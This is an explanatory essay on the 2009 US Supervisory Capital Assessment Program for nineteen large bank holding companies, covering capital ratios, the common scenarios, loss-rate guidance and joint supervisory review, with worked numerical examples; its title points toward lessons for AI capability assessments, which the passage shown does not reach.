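# The 2009 US bank stress tests as an exercise in pooling comparable data, and what could carry over to AI capability assessments

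## What was unknown about the largest US banks in early 2009

The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) was a stress test that three federal agencies ran on the nineteen largest US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks, called "banks" here) from February to May 2009, during the worst financial crisis in decades. A stress test estimates how an institution would fare under a specified set of bad events. Each bank estimated its losses under the same assumed conditions, agency staff corrected the estimates, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published the results for each bank by name. Ten banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, and nine of them raised their share without new government money. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the test, described it in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2013) as one of the critical turning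 points of the crisis. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, called it "remarkably successful". Both men helped make the policy they praise (Michael Barr was at the Treasury in 2009), and researchers still disagree about how much of the recovery the test caused.

### How a bank absorbs losses

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. Unlike depositors and lenders, owners cannot demand their money back, so capital can shrink without the bank defaulting. A small invented bank, with figures in billions of dollars, shows how this works.

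| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | Deposits | 70 |
| Mortgages | 50 | Bonds and other borrowing | 24 |
| Business loans | 30 | Preferred shares | 3 |
| | | Common shares and retained profit | 3 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The bank owes 94 to depositors and lenders, and the remaining 6 is capital. Half of that capital is preferred shares, whose holders receive a set dividend and rank ahead of the common shareholders. Regulators count both halves as tier 1 capital and call the common half tier 1 common capital. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the Federal Reserve paper that published the results, explains that regulators care about the distinction because common equity takes losses first. A bank under strain can also cut the dividend on its common shares and keep the cash.

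A loan to a property developer is more likely to go bad than a government bond, so regulators multiply each asset by a weight for its riskiness. The sum of these weighted amounts is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The US rules of the time gave weights of roughly 0 to cash and government bonds, 0.5 to mortgages and 1 to business loans. With these weights, the invented bank has 0 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 1 × 30 = 55 of risk-weighted assets. Its tier 1 ratio is 6/55, or 10.9 percent, and its tier 1 common ratio is 3/55, or 5.5 percent. The nineteen real banks, taken together, had similar ratios at the end of 2008, at 10.7 and 5.3 percent.

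Before a bad loan costs the owners anything, the bank can draw on two other resources. Loan loss reserves are money the bank has already deducted from its profits for loans it expects to fail. The 80 of loans in the table, for example, might be 82 lent less a reserve of 2. Pre-provision net revenue is what the bank earns from interest and fees after ordinary expenses but before credit losses, say 1.5 a year. If borrowers default on 5 of the 82 over two years, the reserve covers 2 and two years of revenue cover the other 3, so the owners have lost nothing so far. But the bank starts the third year with an empty reserve and more doubtful loans. Putting 2 back into the reserve reduces common equity from 3 to 1.

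Leaving aside taxes and dividends, the tier 1 ratio is now 4/55, or 7.3 percent, and the tier 1 common ratio is 1.8 percent. SCAP required 6 and 4 percent, so this bank would meet the first requirement but not the second. If borrowers had defaulted on 9 instead of 5, the bank would have no capital left. Loan losses of about 6 percent therefore leave the bank thinly capitalized, and losses of about 11 percent leave it insolvent. A prospective lender needs a fairly narrow estimate of those losses.

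### Why the reported ratios no longer reassured anyone

The nineteen banks and the firms they had taken over lost about $400 billion in the six quarters to the end of 2008, according to an estimate in the Federal Reserve's paper on the design of the test, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The banks had $412.5 billion of tier 1 common capital left, about as much as had been lost. In a May speech also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Bernanke (2009) gave a lower figure of about $325 billion for losses on loans and securities. He counted separately almost $65 billion that acquiring banks had written off the troubled loans of the firms they bought, which would account for most of the gap.

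All nineteen banks nevertheless reported more capital than the rules required, many by a wide margin, but this reassured few people. Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote in *Macroprudential Supervision of Financial Institutions* (2009) that the regulatory standards were by then no longer a credible measure of whether a bank had enough capital.

One reason was the make-up of the capital. Citigroup's tier 1 ratio was 11.9 percent, above the group's average, but its tier 1 common ratio was 2.3 percent. Nearly all the rest of its tier 1 capital was of kinds that protect a bank less under strain. The risk weights were another weakness, because they apply to broad classes of assets. In a letter of 24 February 2009, described in a legal summary on Mondaq, the Federal Reserve reminded banks that risk-based ratios do not explicitly account for the quality of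 individual portfolios. Two banks with equal amounts of mortgages could report the same risk-weighted assets even if one had lent carefully and the other had lent at the top of the boom to people who could not repay.

Accounting rules also made it harder for outsiders to estimate the banks' losses. Most of the assets at most of the nineteen banks were loans that the bank meant to hold until repayment. A bank records such loans at roughly what borrowers owe, minus the reserve, and lowers the figure only when repayment becomes doubtful. The Federal Reserve defended this treatment because market prices in a panic can fall well below what borrowers will eventually pay. But outsiders could learn very little from a December 2008 balance sheet about defaults in 2009 and 2010, the losses everybody was worried about.

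Concern about losses had also spread to most of what a large bank owns. At first the losses were concentrated in a few areas, such as subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) and certain complex securities. By early 2009, as Bernanke described it, the concern extended to prime mortgages, credit cards, car loans, commercial property and corporate bankruptcies.

### Three agencies and no common picture

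Several agencies shared responsibility for supervising these companies. The Federal Reserve oversaw each holding company as a whole. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervised the nationally chartered banks inside them. Dugan (2010), who then headed the OCC, wrote in *The Stress Test Program One Year Later* that the agency was the primary bank supervisor at eight of the nineteen companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits and supervised some of the state-chartered banks.

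Together, these agencies knew a great deal, and the OCC kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks every day. But an ordinary examination covered one business line or asset class at one firm, and examiners were not routinely required to compare one bank's mortgages with another's. Holding companies filed a common quarterly report, the Y-9C, with the Federal Reserve, but its categories were too coarse for estimating mortgage losses. During SCAP, the agencies had to send out new forms to get a more detailed breakdown of mortgage portfolios.

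Four of the nineteen had not filed a Y-9C by the end of 2008. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, both investment banks, won approval to become bank holding companies on 22 September 2008. American Express won approval in November, and GMAC, a lender that specialised in car loans, on 24 December. The first three began filing for the first quarter of 2009 and GMAC for the second, so SCAP was over or nearly over by the time they filed.

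Many of the banks themselves could not quickly and consistently add up their exposures across products, business lines and legal entities during the test, according to a wire report carried by ForexLive. Some were still combining their systems with those of firms they had just bought.

The Federal Reserve had required banks to run stress tests since 1998, and these might have filled the gap. *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), the fullest account of how they were run, is a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. It found that most banks tested portfolio by portfolio, with commercial property in one exercise and trading in another, so they never worked out how a general recession would affect the whole company's capital. At one bank, the finance and risk staff ran separate tests and did not discuss them with each other. Another bank had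 run tests on and off for about twenty years, usually when the economy was already getting worse. The tests used mild assumptions, partly because people choose milder ones in good times. Banks had to report the results only if the Federal Reserve asked.

Between 2006 and 2008, supervisors carried out several horizontal reviews, which examined the same subject at several firms at once. They found that the banks' stress tests were too mild, too infrequent and too narrow, and that senior managers and directors paid them little attention. GAO concluded that regulators did not press the banks hard enough to fix these weaknesses and in some cases did not grasp how serious they were. Whether anyone checked a bank's stress tests at all depended on the team assigned to that bank. Even if a supervisor had collected every bank's tests in 2008, the results would not have been comparable, because each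 bank chose its own scenario, portfolios and definition of "severe".

The agencies also had trouble coordinating their work. In 2007 OCC examiners complained that poor coordination was hampering the Federal Reserve's horizontal reviews. That year a bank told GAO that the two agencies had at first given it conflicting information on an important policy, and that the Federal Reserve had duplicated work by gathering information without consulting the OCC. These accounts come from some examiners and a single bank, so they can't show how common such problems were. They do suggest that the agencies had no ready-made process for a joint exercise covering nineteen companies.

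### Why investors marked down every bank

According to Barr, many large banks could not credibly answer questions about their exposure to property losses in the autumn of 2008, so investors assumed the worst. To see why, suppose that half the banks are sound, with shares worth $50, and half are weak, with shares worth $10. An investor who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than $30 for either. Managers of a sound bank who believe its shares are worth $50 will not want to sell new ones at $30, so the banks keenest to sell will mostly be weak. Investors expect this and offer less than $30.

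A bank in this position cannot easily prove its health by raising capital because, as Feldberg and Metrick (2021) note in *Stress Tests and Policy*, doing so sends a warning signal that all firms try to avoid. Consistent with this, sales of new common shares by US banks and thrifts (savings institutions) fell from $23.5 billion in the last quarter of 2008 to $0.2 billion in the first quarter of 2009, according to GAO.

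In early 2009, supervisors had the best information about the banks, but they could not simply tell investors which ones were sound. Bank balance sheets are too complex for depositors to judge, so governments insure deposits and employ examiners to assess the banks. Examiners traditionally keep their findings secret, and regulations forbid banks to disclose them. Feldberg and Metrick see good reasons for this secrecy, chiefly that bankers speak more openly in private.

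Share prices would have been about as low if investors had understood the banks perfectly well and rightly expected enormous losses, so the low prices do not prove that ignorance was the main problem. Bernanke thought that investors both expected high loss rates and saw an unusually wide range of possible ones. Better information can narrow that range, but a bank whose loans really are bad still needs new capital or a rescuer.

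The damage spread from shareholders to the wider economy. When banks worry about running short of capital, they lend less. Businesses and households then spend less, and more borrowers default, which reduces the banks' capital further. Hirtle and colleagues describe breaking this loop as a key objective of SCAP.

### The rescue law and the announcement of 10 February 2009

Congress had already authorized up to $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of October 2008. The Treasury used much of it to buy preferred shares in banks, and by May 2009 it held $216 billion of them in the nineteen largest alone. The FDIC guaranteed new bank debt, and the Federal Reserve lent freely. Bernanke credited these measures with averting serious threats to the financial system in autumn 2008, while Dugan judged that the first round of TARP money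 had brought only temporary stability.

Part of the trouble was that the capital came as preferred shares, which raised banks' tier 1 ratios but not their tier 1 common ratios. According to Feldberg and Metrick, the Treasury also invested in banks that had passed a test of their current viability, and investors remained "skittish" because they wanted to know about the following two years.

The Obama administration took office in January 2009 and at first focused mostly on schemes for buying bad assets from the banks. Timothy Geithner, the new Treasury secretary, proposed a stress test that the government would run in public. Ross, Rhee and Metrick report in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, a Yale case study, that the plan arose from the Treasury's doubt that enough private money would arrive soon to break the cycle in which a perceived shortage of capital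 destroyed confidence in individual banks. On 10 February the Treasury announced its Financial Stability Plan, and the stress test was one of its less prominent parts. Banks found to be short of capital could get it from the government if private investors would not supply it.

The announcement of the test was poorly received. Dugan, whose agency helped to run the test, said a year later that the announcement had increased uncertainty and "made things worse". The results took almost three months, and officials said very little in the meantime. People came to see the test as a way of deciding which banks would survive, which would fail, and which the government might nationalize. Analysts ran their own tests on imperfect information.

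Prices moved the same way between the first trading days of February and March. By GAO's figures, shares in eighteen of the nineteen banks fell by about a fifth on average (the other bank had no stock market listing). The yearly cost of insuring $100 of a bank's debt against default, averaged over twelve of the nineteen, rose from $3.28 to $6.14. But the economic news was also bad that month, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 15 percent, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the announcement. Dugan's opinion carries some weight because he was admitting a fault in a program he otherwise praised. GAO heard a similar concern in its interviews, that the long wait between announcement and results may have made the uncertainty worse.

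## February and March 2009: one scenario and one form for nineteen banks

The agencies started work on 25 February 2009, and the banks sent in their first estimates in early March. Every US-owned bank holding company with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2008 had to take part. Hirtle and colleagues point out that a minimum size was easy to apply and explain, though it may have left out smaller companies with important roles, such as running payment systems.

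A bank's estimate of its losses depends on what it owns, but also on how deep a recession it assumes, which day's balance sheet it uses, how many years it looks ahead and what it counts as a loss. The agencies set the last four for all nineteen banks so that supervisors could learn more about the banks' assets by comparing their estimates.

### The two scenarios

Economists and supervisors from the agencies wrote two scenarios. The baseline followed what professional forecasters expected in February 2009, and the more adverse scenario assumed a deeper and longer recession.

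| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (real GDP, percent) | −2.0 | 2.1 | −3.3 | 0.5 |
| Unemployment (yearly average, percent) | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| House prices (change over the year, percent) | −14 | −4 | −22 | −7 |

The agencies set baseline growth and unemployment by averaging three published surveys of forecasters: Consensus Forecasts, Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their forecasts for 2010 unemployment were 9.0, 8.7 and 8.8 percent, so the baseline figure was 8.8. The baseline for house prices came from futures on a ten-city price index and a special question in the Blue Chip survey. Using outside forecasts made it harder to accuse the agencies of inventing a convenient baseline.

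For the more adverse scenario, supervisors considered how wrong forecasters had been in the past and how uncertain they were at the time. Using the errors in Blue Chip forecasts since the late 1970s, the Federal Reserve's design paper estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that unemployment would average at least 10.3 percent in 2010. The probabilities forecasters gave in two surveys implied a roughly 15 percent chance that growth would be at least as low, and unemployment at least as high, as in the scenario.

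House prices in the more adverse scenario fell by about 27 percent over the two years, compared with about 17 percent in the baseline. The agencies used the swings in house prices since 1900 to estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that prices would fall this far below the baseline. They did not publish the chance that growth, unemployment and house prices would all turn out this badly together, but it can't be higher than the lowest of the separate chances.

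The agencies wanted conditions that were "severe but plausible", but the economy got worse while they worked. By late April, forecasters expected unemployment to average 9.3 percent in 2010, half a point more than they had forecast in February but still a point below the more adverse scenario. The actual rate reached 9.4 percent in May. According to *US stress tests serious concerns remain warns Congress*, the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the TARP money, warned that this cast doubt on the scenario's 8.9 percent average for 2009.

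The scenario described the whole economy with only three variables. Hirtle and colleagues explain that the agencies kept the list short on purpose, because the same recession hurts different banks in different ways. A longer list might still have left out a variable that mattered a great deal to one bank, or not made it severe enough. Banks could also adapt the assumptions to their own business. A lender with most of its mortgages in one region, for instance, needed to consider house prices there as well as the ten-city index.

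### What the banks had to fill in

Each bank filled in the same template twice, once for each scenario. In one part it listed its loans in twelve categories, with the balance at the end of 2008 and the expected losses for 2009, 2010 and in total. It then added its securities and, if it was one of the largest traders, its trading positions. In the remaining parts it estimated its income, its reserves and the capital it would have at the end of each year.

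Most of the categories came from reports that bank holding companies already filed with the Federal Reserve. Supervisors could therefore check a bank's answers against its earlier filings, and banks did not have to re-sort all their loans in a couple of weeks. Banks whose models used finer categories could send those figures too. According to GAO, most banks found the data requests clear. The agencies held conference calls with the banks three times a week and circulated answers to common questions, which made banks less likely to interpret the same line of the form differently.

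The test used each bank's loans and securities as they stood on 31 December 2008, adjusted for any large merger or sale since then. Banks mostly could not count on new business or cost cuts. Hirtle and colleagues note that a bank could not pass by planning to shrink. The rule also kept banks from passing by promising to lend more wisely. Bank officials told GAO that this made the test harsher than a real recession, because they had tightened their standards and new loans would probably be safer than old ones. Some also said they would have laid off staff if the economy had become that bad.

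The test covered more than the assets on each bank's published balance sheet at the fixed date. Banks had to estimate losses on credit they had promised but customers had not yet used, because customers tend to draw on it when money is short. Banks had also moved assets into separate legal entities that did not appear on their balance sheets. An accounting change due in January 2010 would bring about $900 billion of these assets back, so the agencies added about $700 billion to risk-weighted assets. Without this adjustment, a bank that had moved more assets off its balance sheet would have looked safer than one that had kept them.

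Mergers distorted the comparison too. Suppose a bank took over loans on which borrowers owed $100 million and recorded them at $80 million because it expected many to default. If $25 million then goes unpaid, the bank loses only $5 million more, because it has already written off $20 million. The agencies therefore estimated losses on the full amount owed and subtracted the discount. These discounts totaled more than $90 billion across the nineteen banks.

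Banks estimated their losses and income for 2009 and 2010. A longer period would have included more of the losses on loans made in 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were lax, but estimates for later years would have been much less reliable. Banks also had to end 2010 with enough reserves to cover the losses expected in 2011.

The agencies calculated every bank's reserve for 2011 in a similar way. For old loans, they took each bank's loss rate for 2010 and lowered it by the average improvement that banks expected for 2011. For new loans, they used loss rates from 2007. Some banks complained to GAO that the requirement amounted to a third year of stress.

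Banks reported pre-provision net revenue, the money a bank earns before credit losses, on the form as interest income, other income and expenses. A bank that expected to earn much more than in 2008, despite a deeper recession, needed strong evidence unless one-off events had reduced its 2008 income. It also had to explain any market share growth it assumed. The nineteen banks could not all gain market share from one another, and comparing their forecasts side by side makes this kind of optimism easier to spot.

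### The indicative loss rates

The scenarios still left banks to work out how an unemployment rate of 10.3 percent would translate into a dollar loss on credit cards. To guide these estimates, the agencies gave every bank a range of likely loss rates for each loan category. The rates below, which the Federal Reserve published with the results in May, are the percentage of each kind of loan that banks would lose over the two years.

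| Kind of loan | Baseline | More adverse |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages, prime | 1.5–2.5 | 3–4 |
| First mortgages, Alt-A (between prime and subprime, often with little proof of income) | 7.5–9.5 | 9.5–13 |
| First mortgages, subprime | 15–20 | 21–28 |
| Second mortgages for a fixed sum | 18–20 | 22–25 |
| Credit lines secured on a home | 6–8 | 8–11 |
| Commercial and industrial loans | 3–4 | 5–8 |
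| Construction and land development | 8–12 | 15–18 |
| Apartment buildings | 3.5–6.5 | 10–11 |
| Other commercial property | 4–5 | 7–9 |
| Credit cards | 12–17 | 18–20 |
| Other consumer loans, such as car loans | 4–6 | 8–12 |
| Other loans | 2–4 | 4–10 |

The agencies worked out these ranges with several methods, some existing and some built for the test. For credit cards and business loans, they mainly looked at how past losses had moved with unemployment and other economic conditions. This worked less well for mortgages, because banks had no recent experience of such a steep fall in house prices. The agencies therefore relied more on models of individual mortgages, and also studied the mortgages of failing banks.

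A bank could submit a loss estimate outside a range, but it had to provide strong evidence, especially if the estimate was below the minimum. A bank with unusually careful lending could still argue for a low estimate, but a bank would have trouble justifying one by optimism alone.

Common guidance can also make the answers less informative, because if every bank copies the middle of the range, supervisors only get back their own estimate. Some banks told GAO that the Federal Reserve worked hard to keep estimates in line with the ranges. The final figures still differed widely. For first mortgages as a whole, the guidance for the more adverse scenario was 7 to 8.5 percent, but the supervisors' final estimates ranged from 3.4 percent at one bank to nearly 12 percent at another. The Federal Reserve attributed the spread to differences in the loans, such as where and when the banks had made them.

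Several bank officials also complained that they had to document every assumption while the Federal Reserve did not fully explain how it estimated losses. The Congressional Oversight Panel found the link between the three economic variables and the loan losses unclear. This matters because nearly all the officials GAO asked thought the loss rates were a better indication of how strict the test was than the economic assumptions were. An outsider could see how bad the assumed recession was, but not how the Federal Reserve used it to arrive at a loss of 18 to 20 percent on credit cards.

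### One market shock for the five largest traders

Loan loss rates are of little use for the shares, bonds and derivatives that a bank trades every day, because the bank loses money on them as soon as prices fall. Five banks had more than $100 billion of trading assets: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley. Each had to estimate how much it would lose if market prices moved all at once by as much as they had between 30 June and 31 December 2008, the period in which Lehman Brothers failed. For example, a share that had lost a third of its value in those months would lose another third.

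The five banks applied the shock to the positions they held at the close of trading on 20 February 2009. Trading positions change quickly, so December figures would have been badly out of date. Because the shock was instantaneous, no bank could assume that its traders would sell in time. The five also had to estimate losses from trading partners that might default, and to list the positions they included and the price changes they used. They assumed no further trading losses in the baseline.

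The other fourteen banks did not have to run this shock, even if they did some trading. The shock repeated one particular crisis, so a position that had done well in late 2008 would do well again in the test. The agencies also asked for recent results from the banks' ordinary tests, which used shocks the banks had chosen themselves, to compare each bank's usual assumptions with the common shock.

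### Finer data on mortgages and securities

The twelve categories were too broad to distinguish safe prime mortgages from risky ones. Bernanke told a Federal Reserve conference in May that each bank had supplied details of its home loans in a standardized format. The banks broke down their mortgages by product type, the borrower's credit score, the year and location of the loan, how much proof of income the lender had required, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value).

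The loan-to-value ratio matters most when house prices fall. Two families with homes worth $200,000 at the end of 2008 might both count as prime borrowers on the main form, even if one owed $120,000 (a ratio of 60 percent) and the other $190,000 (95 percent). In the more adverse scenario, both homes would be worth about $145,000 two years later. If both families then stopped paying, the lender could sell the homes and recover the whole of the first loan but would lose about $45,000 on the second, before legal and selling costs.

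Because every bank provided the same breakdown, supervisors could run one model over all the portfolios. They found that credit score, loan-to-value ratio, year, place and type of product predicted defaults well. GAO reports that supervisors also had a database covering most of the US mortgages that lenders had packaged into securities, which helped them build their own estimates to compare with the banks'.

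The agencies asked for similar detail on other loans. For credit cards, banks reported credit scores, how much of their credit limits customers were using, and how fast customers were paying off their balances. For commercial property, they reported the type and location of the building, when the loan fell due, and whether the rent covered the loan payments. The due date mattered because property developers often repay an old loan by taking out a new one, which may be impossible if the building has lost much of its value.

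Supervisors needed even finer detail on securities. The nineteen banks held about $1.5 trillion of them outside their trading accounts, more than half in government debt and other very safe bonds. Supervisors concentrated on the rest and examined more than 100,000 individual securities. Banks submitted their holdings and market values as of a fixed date through a Federal Reserve system that could apply the same price changes to every bank's holdings.

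Many of the risky securities were claims on pools of mortgages. In a typical pool, some investors agree to take the first losses in return for a higher yield. Suppose a pool contains $100 million of mortgages and these junior investors absorb the first $10 million of losses. A bank that holds a senior security loses nothing if 8 percent of the pool goes unpaid, but it loses money if 15 percent does. Supervisors used loss rates for the mortgages inside the pools that were consistent with those for mortgages banks held directly, so a bank could not get a milder assumption about borrowers just because it owned their loans through a security.

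The Federal Reserve kept several of the tools it built for the test and later made detailed data collection permanent.

### Unpaid cash or market price

For loans that a bank meant to keep, the agencies counted as losses only the money that borrowers would fail to repay, not the drop in what another investor would pay for the loan. In early 2009 the two could differ widely. If borrowers were likely to repay $92 of every $100 they owed, a buyer might still offer only $70, because few investors had spare cash and those who did wanted a high return for taking a risk. The bank's loss would be $8 by the agencies' method and $30 at the market price.

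Bernanke argued for the lower figure on the grounds that banks have deposits to fund their loans and can wait for repayment, so they need not sell at panic prices. The design paper added that banks know more than outsiders about the loans they have made. The method also matched the accounting rules for such loans. Switching to market prices would have required pricing millions of loans that nobody was trading.

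The weak point is the assumption that a bank can wait. If depositors and lenders want their money back, the bank may have to sell the loan for $70, and the $30 loss becomes real. SCAP did not cover this danger, although banks had to consider what their funding would cost when they forecast their income. The assumption was easier to defend in 2009 than usual because the government was already supporting the banks' funding. The agencies also did not discount future payments, so a loan repaid in full two years late counted as no loss.

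Supervisors counted no loss on a security if they judged that the mortgages or other loans behind it would bring in enough cash. Otherwise, they wrote it down to its market value. On 9 April, new accounting guidance gave banks more room to avoid such write-downs if they did not expect to sell, and some agency staff wanted to follow it. The agencies accepted the guidance for the baseline but not for the more adverse scenario, because a bank might have to sell in a deep recession.

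Two banks exposed to the same risky mortgages could show different losses if one held the loans and the other held a security backed by them. The agencies had standardized the expected defaults, but the size of the loss still depended on the legal form of the asset. They applied the same rule to all nineteen banks, though, and anyone who knew the rule could allow for it.

Outside estimates were much harder to compare. Some analysts valued loans at market prices, others counted losses over the whole life of a loan, and others included losses that banks had already taken since 2007. Many estimates covered the entire banking system, not just these nineteen companies. Two analysts could therefore agree about how borrowers would fare and still publish totals that differed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

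### A worked example

Suppose that two invented banks each have $100 billion of first mortgages. In the more adverse scenario, Bank A expects to lose $4.4 billion and Bank B $9.3 billion. From these totals alone, an outsider can't tell whether Bank A has better loans or is more optimistic. The template gives more to work with (amounts in billions of dollars):

| | Bank A: loans | Loss rate | Loss | Bank B: loans | Loss rate | Loss |
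|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 80 | 2% | 1.6 | 60 | 3.5% | 2.1 |
| Alt-A | 10 | 8% | 0.8 | 20 | 11% | 2.2 |
| Subprime | 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 20 | 25% | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 4.4% | 4.4 | 100 | 9.3% | 9.3 |

Bank A has fewer risky loans and expects a smaller share of each kind of loan to fail. To separate the two effects, a supervisor can apply Bank B's loss rates to Bank A's loans, which gives 2.8 + 1.1 + 2.5 = 6.4. The mix of loans therefore accounts for 2.9 of the 4.9 gap, and the loss rates account for the other 2.0.

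The split depends on whose rates the supervisor uses. If the supervisor applies Bank A's rates to both banks, the mix accounts for only 2.4 of the gap and the rates for 2.5. A common set of loss rates resolves this because every bank is compared with the same rates. Bank A has to justify its figures because its rates are all below the agencies' ranges, while Bank B's are all within them.

Bank A might reply that its subprime borrowers owe much less on their homes than other banks' borrowers. Supervisors can check this against the detailed mortgage data. If Bank A's borrowers typically owe 60 percent of the home's value and Bank B's owe 95 percent, some or all of the remaining 2.0 also comes from the loans, and Bank A may be right. If the borrowers look alike on every measure, Bank A is probably too hopeful, and supervisors have grounds to raise its estimate.

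### What the banks still decided for themselves

Each bank used its own models to estimate its losses under the scenarios, and these models could produce different estimates for identical loans. Banks also had to fill in whatever the scenarios left open. Hirtle and colleagues report that banks assumed different paths for interest rates and different share prices, both of which affect a bank's income. Supervisors removed some of these differences when they reviewed the estimates in March and April. Hirtle and colleagues concluded that a future test would need to strike a better balance between keeping the list of variables short and specifying enough detail to keep the banks consistent.

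Business loans had a similar problem. Banks reported them by industry and by their own internal credit ratings, and a middling grade at one bank might not mean the same at another. Many banks had estimated how likely borrowers with each grade were to default, and the agencies' analysts had to do this for the rest.

The test did not cover a sudden loss of funding, damage to a bank's reputation, or losses from fraud or failed computer systems. These risks are hard to express as a loss rate, and the agencies expected banks to study them in their own tests.

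Critics also objected that one set of assumptions could not suit nineteen such different companies. The group included MetLife, which was mainly an insurer; American Express, which depended on its cards; and State Street, which looked after securities for other investors. Some banks told GAO that their own tests used variables missing from SCAP, such as disability claims or consumer confidence. A test built around one company's business can describe that company better, but the banks' earlier tests had been built this way, and supervisors could not compare them.

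The agencies left room for unusual businesses by requiring banks to report any large loss that the template did not cover, but supervisors had no common range to check these losses against.

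## March and April 2009: joint teams check the banks' estimates

The banks submitted their estimates in early March. More than 150 people from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC then checked the figures and changed many of them before late April, when the agencies told each bank how much capital it seemed to need. The teams included senior supervisors, examiners who worked on site at the banks, economists, accountants, lawyers and financial analysts. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, but one of its officials told GAO that it generally took no part in designing or running the test, though the Federal Reserve kept it informed.

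All three agencies had members on every team. The Analytical Group started first and produced the two scenarios and the indicative loss rates. The OCC offered its own models for certain portfolios. FDIC officials told GAO that drawing on so many experts helped validate the loss assumptions and made people more confident in the results.

The Supervisory Analytical and Advisory Teams then reviewed the banks' submissions. Each team covered one subject across all nineteen banks. One handled mortgages and other consumer loans, another handled business loans and commercial property, and others handled securities, trading positions, revenue and reserves. Specialists in accounting, capital rules and economic modeling advised the teams.

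This reversed the usual arrangement, in which a team of examiners covers one bank. The agencies still relied on those examiners to tell the subject teams whether a bank's account of its lending matched the findings of earlier examinations.

### From first submission to revised estimate

A subject team first checked whether a submission explained its data, methods and assumptions well enough for anyone to analyze it. If not, the team asked for more. In a 2010 speech, *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests*, Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo said the teams then looked for weak methods, missing information and overly optimistic assumptions, and examiners discussed these in detail with bank managers. The discussions led to many changes.

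Supervisors then used their judgment to adjust the banks' figures, based on how much a bank's estimated losses changed when its assumptions did, how the bank compared with others, and what they already knew about it. Because such judgments can vary between supervisors, the teams also ran their own models on the standardized data, using the same method for every bank. They combined the adjusted figures and the model results into one set of estimates for each bank.

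According to Hirtle and colleagues, the final loss figures drew on three sources. Economists at the agencies estimated industry-wide losses, supervisors estimated each bank's losses from its loan data, and each bank supplied its own estimate. Statisticians have generally found that an average of several forecasts is more accurate than any single one, especially when old patterns may no longer hold.

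The three sources were not completely independent. The supervisors' models ran largely on data from the banks, so if a bank had recorded its borrowers' credit scores wrongly, its own estimate and the supervisors' estimate would share the error. The models were also new. *Structural and cyclical macroprudential objectives in supervisory stress testing* (Hirtle, 2018) calls them "somewhat primitive" and cites the early state of stress testing as a reason for bringing in such a wide range of specialists.

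### Mortgages

The consumer team assessed first mortgages, fixed-sum second mortgages and home equity credit lines separately. For each, it examined a bank's model and assumptions on their own merits, then compared them with those of similar banks.

Some of the differences between banks' loss estimates came from their assumptions about early repayment and new lending, not from the quality of their loans. Suppose two banks hold identical mortgages worth $100 billion, and each expects to lose 5 percent of whatever borrowers have not yet repaid. If one bank assumes that borrowers will repay a fifth of the money early, by selling their homes or refinancing, it estimates a loss of $4 billion. The other assumes no early repayment and estimates $5 billion. Refinancing is difficult when house prices are falling, so the first bank's estimate may be too low. The team made these assumptions roughly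 consistent across the banks before comparing their results.

The team then ran the portfolios through common models calibrated to data from the whole industry. High credit scores among a bank's borrowers lowered its loss estimate by the same amount as they would have at any other bank. If a bank's own figure did not fit its loans, the team changed the figure.

The banks' credit card estimates seem to have needed less correction. The Federal Reserve's design paper reports that the team's results were generally close to the banks' own once the team had standardized the assumptions. One likely reason is that card lenders, unlike mortgage lenders, had been through similar conditions before.

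### Business loans

The commercial team checked the default probabilities for each bank's internal grades against outside measures of risk, including default estimates from commercial data firms.

For example, suppose a bank has lent $20 billion to companies in the middle of its scale. It expects 6 percent of these loans (by value) to default over two years in the more adverse scenario, and it expects to recover half of what the defaulting companies owe. Its estimated loss is $20 billion × 0.06 × 0.5 = $0.6 billion, or 3 percent of the loans. If evidence from other banks' loans to similar companies points to a default rate of 12 percent, the estimated loss doubles to $1.2 billion, or 6 percent, which is within the agencies' range of 5 to 8 percent for business loans.

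The team used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random inputs, rather than relying on a single default rate. For the loans above, the simulation would try default rates above and below 12 percent and produce a spread of possible losses. Because the team made the same assumptions about similar loans at every bank, it could compare the results with the banks' submissions and adjust those that were out of line. The design paper does not make clear which point in the spread the team used for the comparison.

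For commercial property, the team also had to judge whether owners could refinance. For example, an owner might owe $80 million on a building now worth $90 million. If lenders will advance only 65 percent of the value, a new loan brings in $58.5 million and the owner has to find the other $21.5 million. For loans due in 2009 or 2010, supervisors built a model that estimated the borrower's chance of refinancing by comparing the current loan-to-value ratio with a benchmark. For loans due later, they used commercially available models that also considered whether the rent covered the payments.

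### A stricter rule for revenue

The revenue team read the banks' internal planning reports and studied how each kind of income had moved with the economy. It also changed assumptions that did not fit the scenario, such as a bank's forecast for growth or share prices.

When supervisors estimated lower pre-provision net revenue than the bank did, they used their own estimate. The design paper describes no corresponding rule for when their estimate was higher. Using the lower estimate could therefore increase a bank's capital requirement but never reduce it.

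### What supervisors could learn by comparing banks

Supervisors questioning a bank almost always know less about its loans and customers than its managers do. Their one advantage in information is that they can compare banks. A bank cannot see its competitors' loan files, so its managers may honestly believe that their lending was careful without knowing how careful other banks were.

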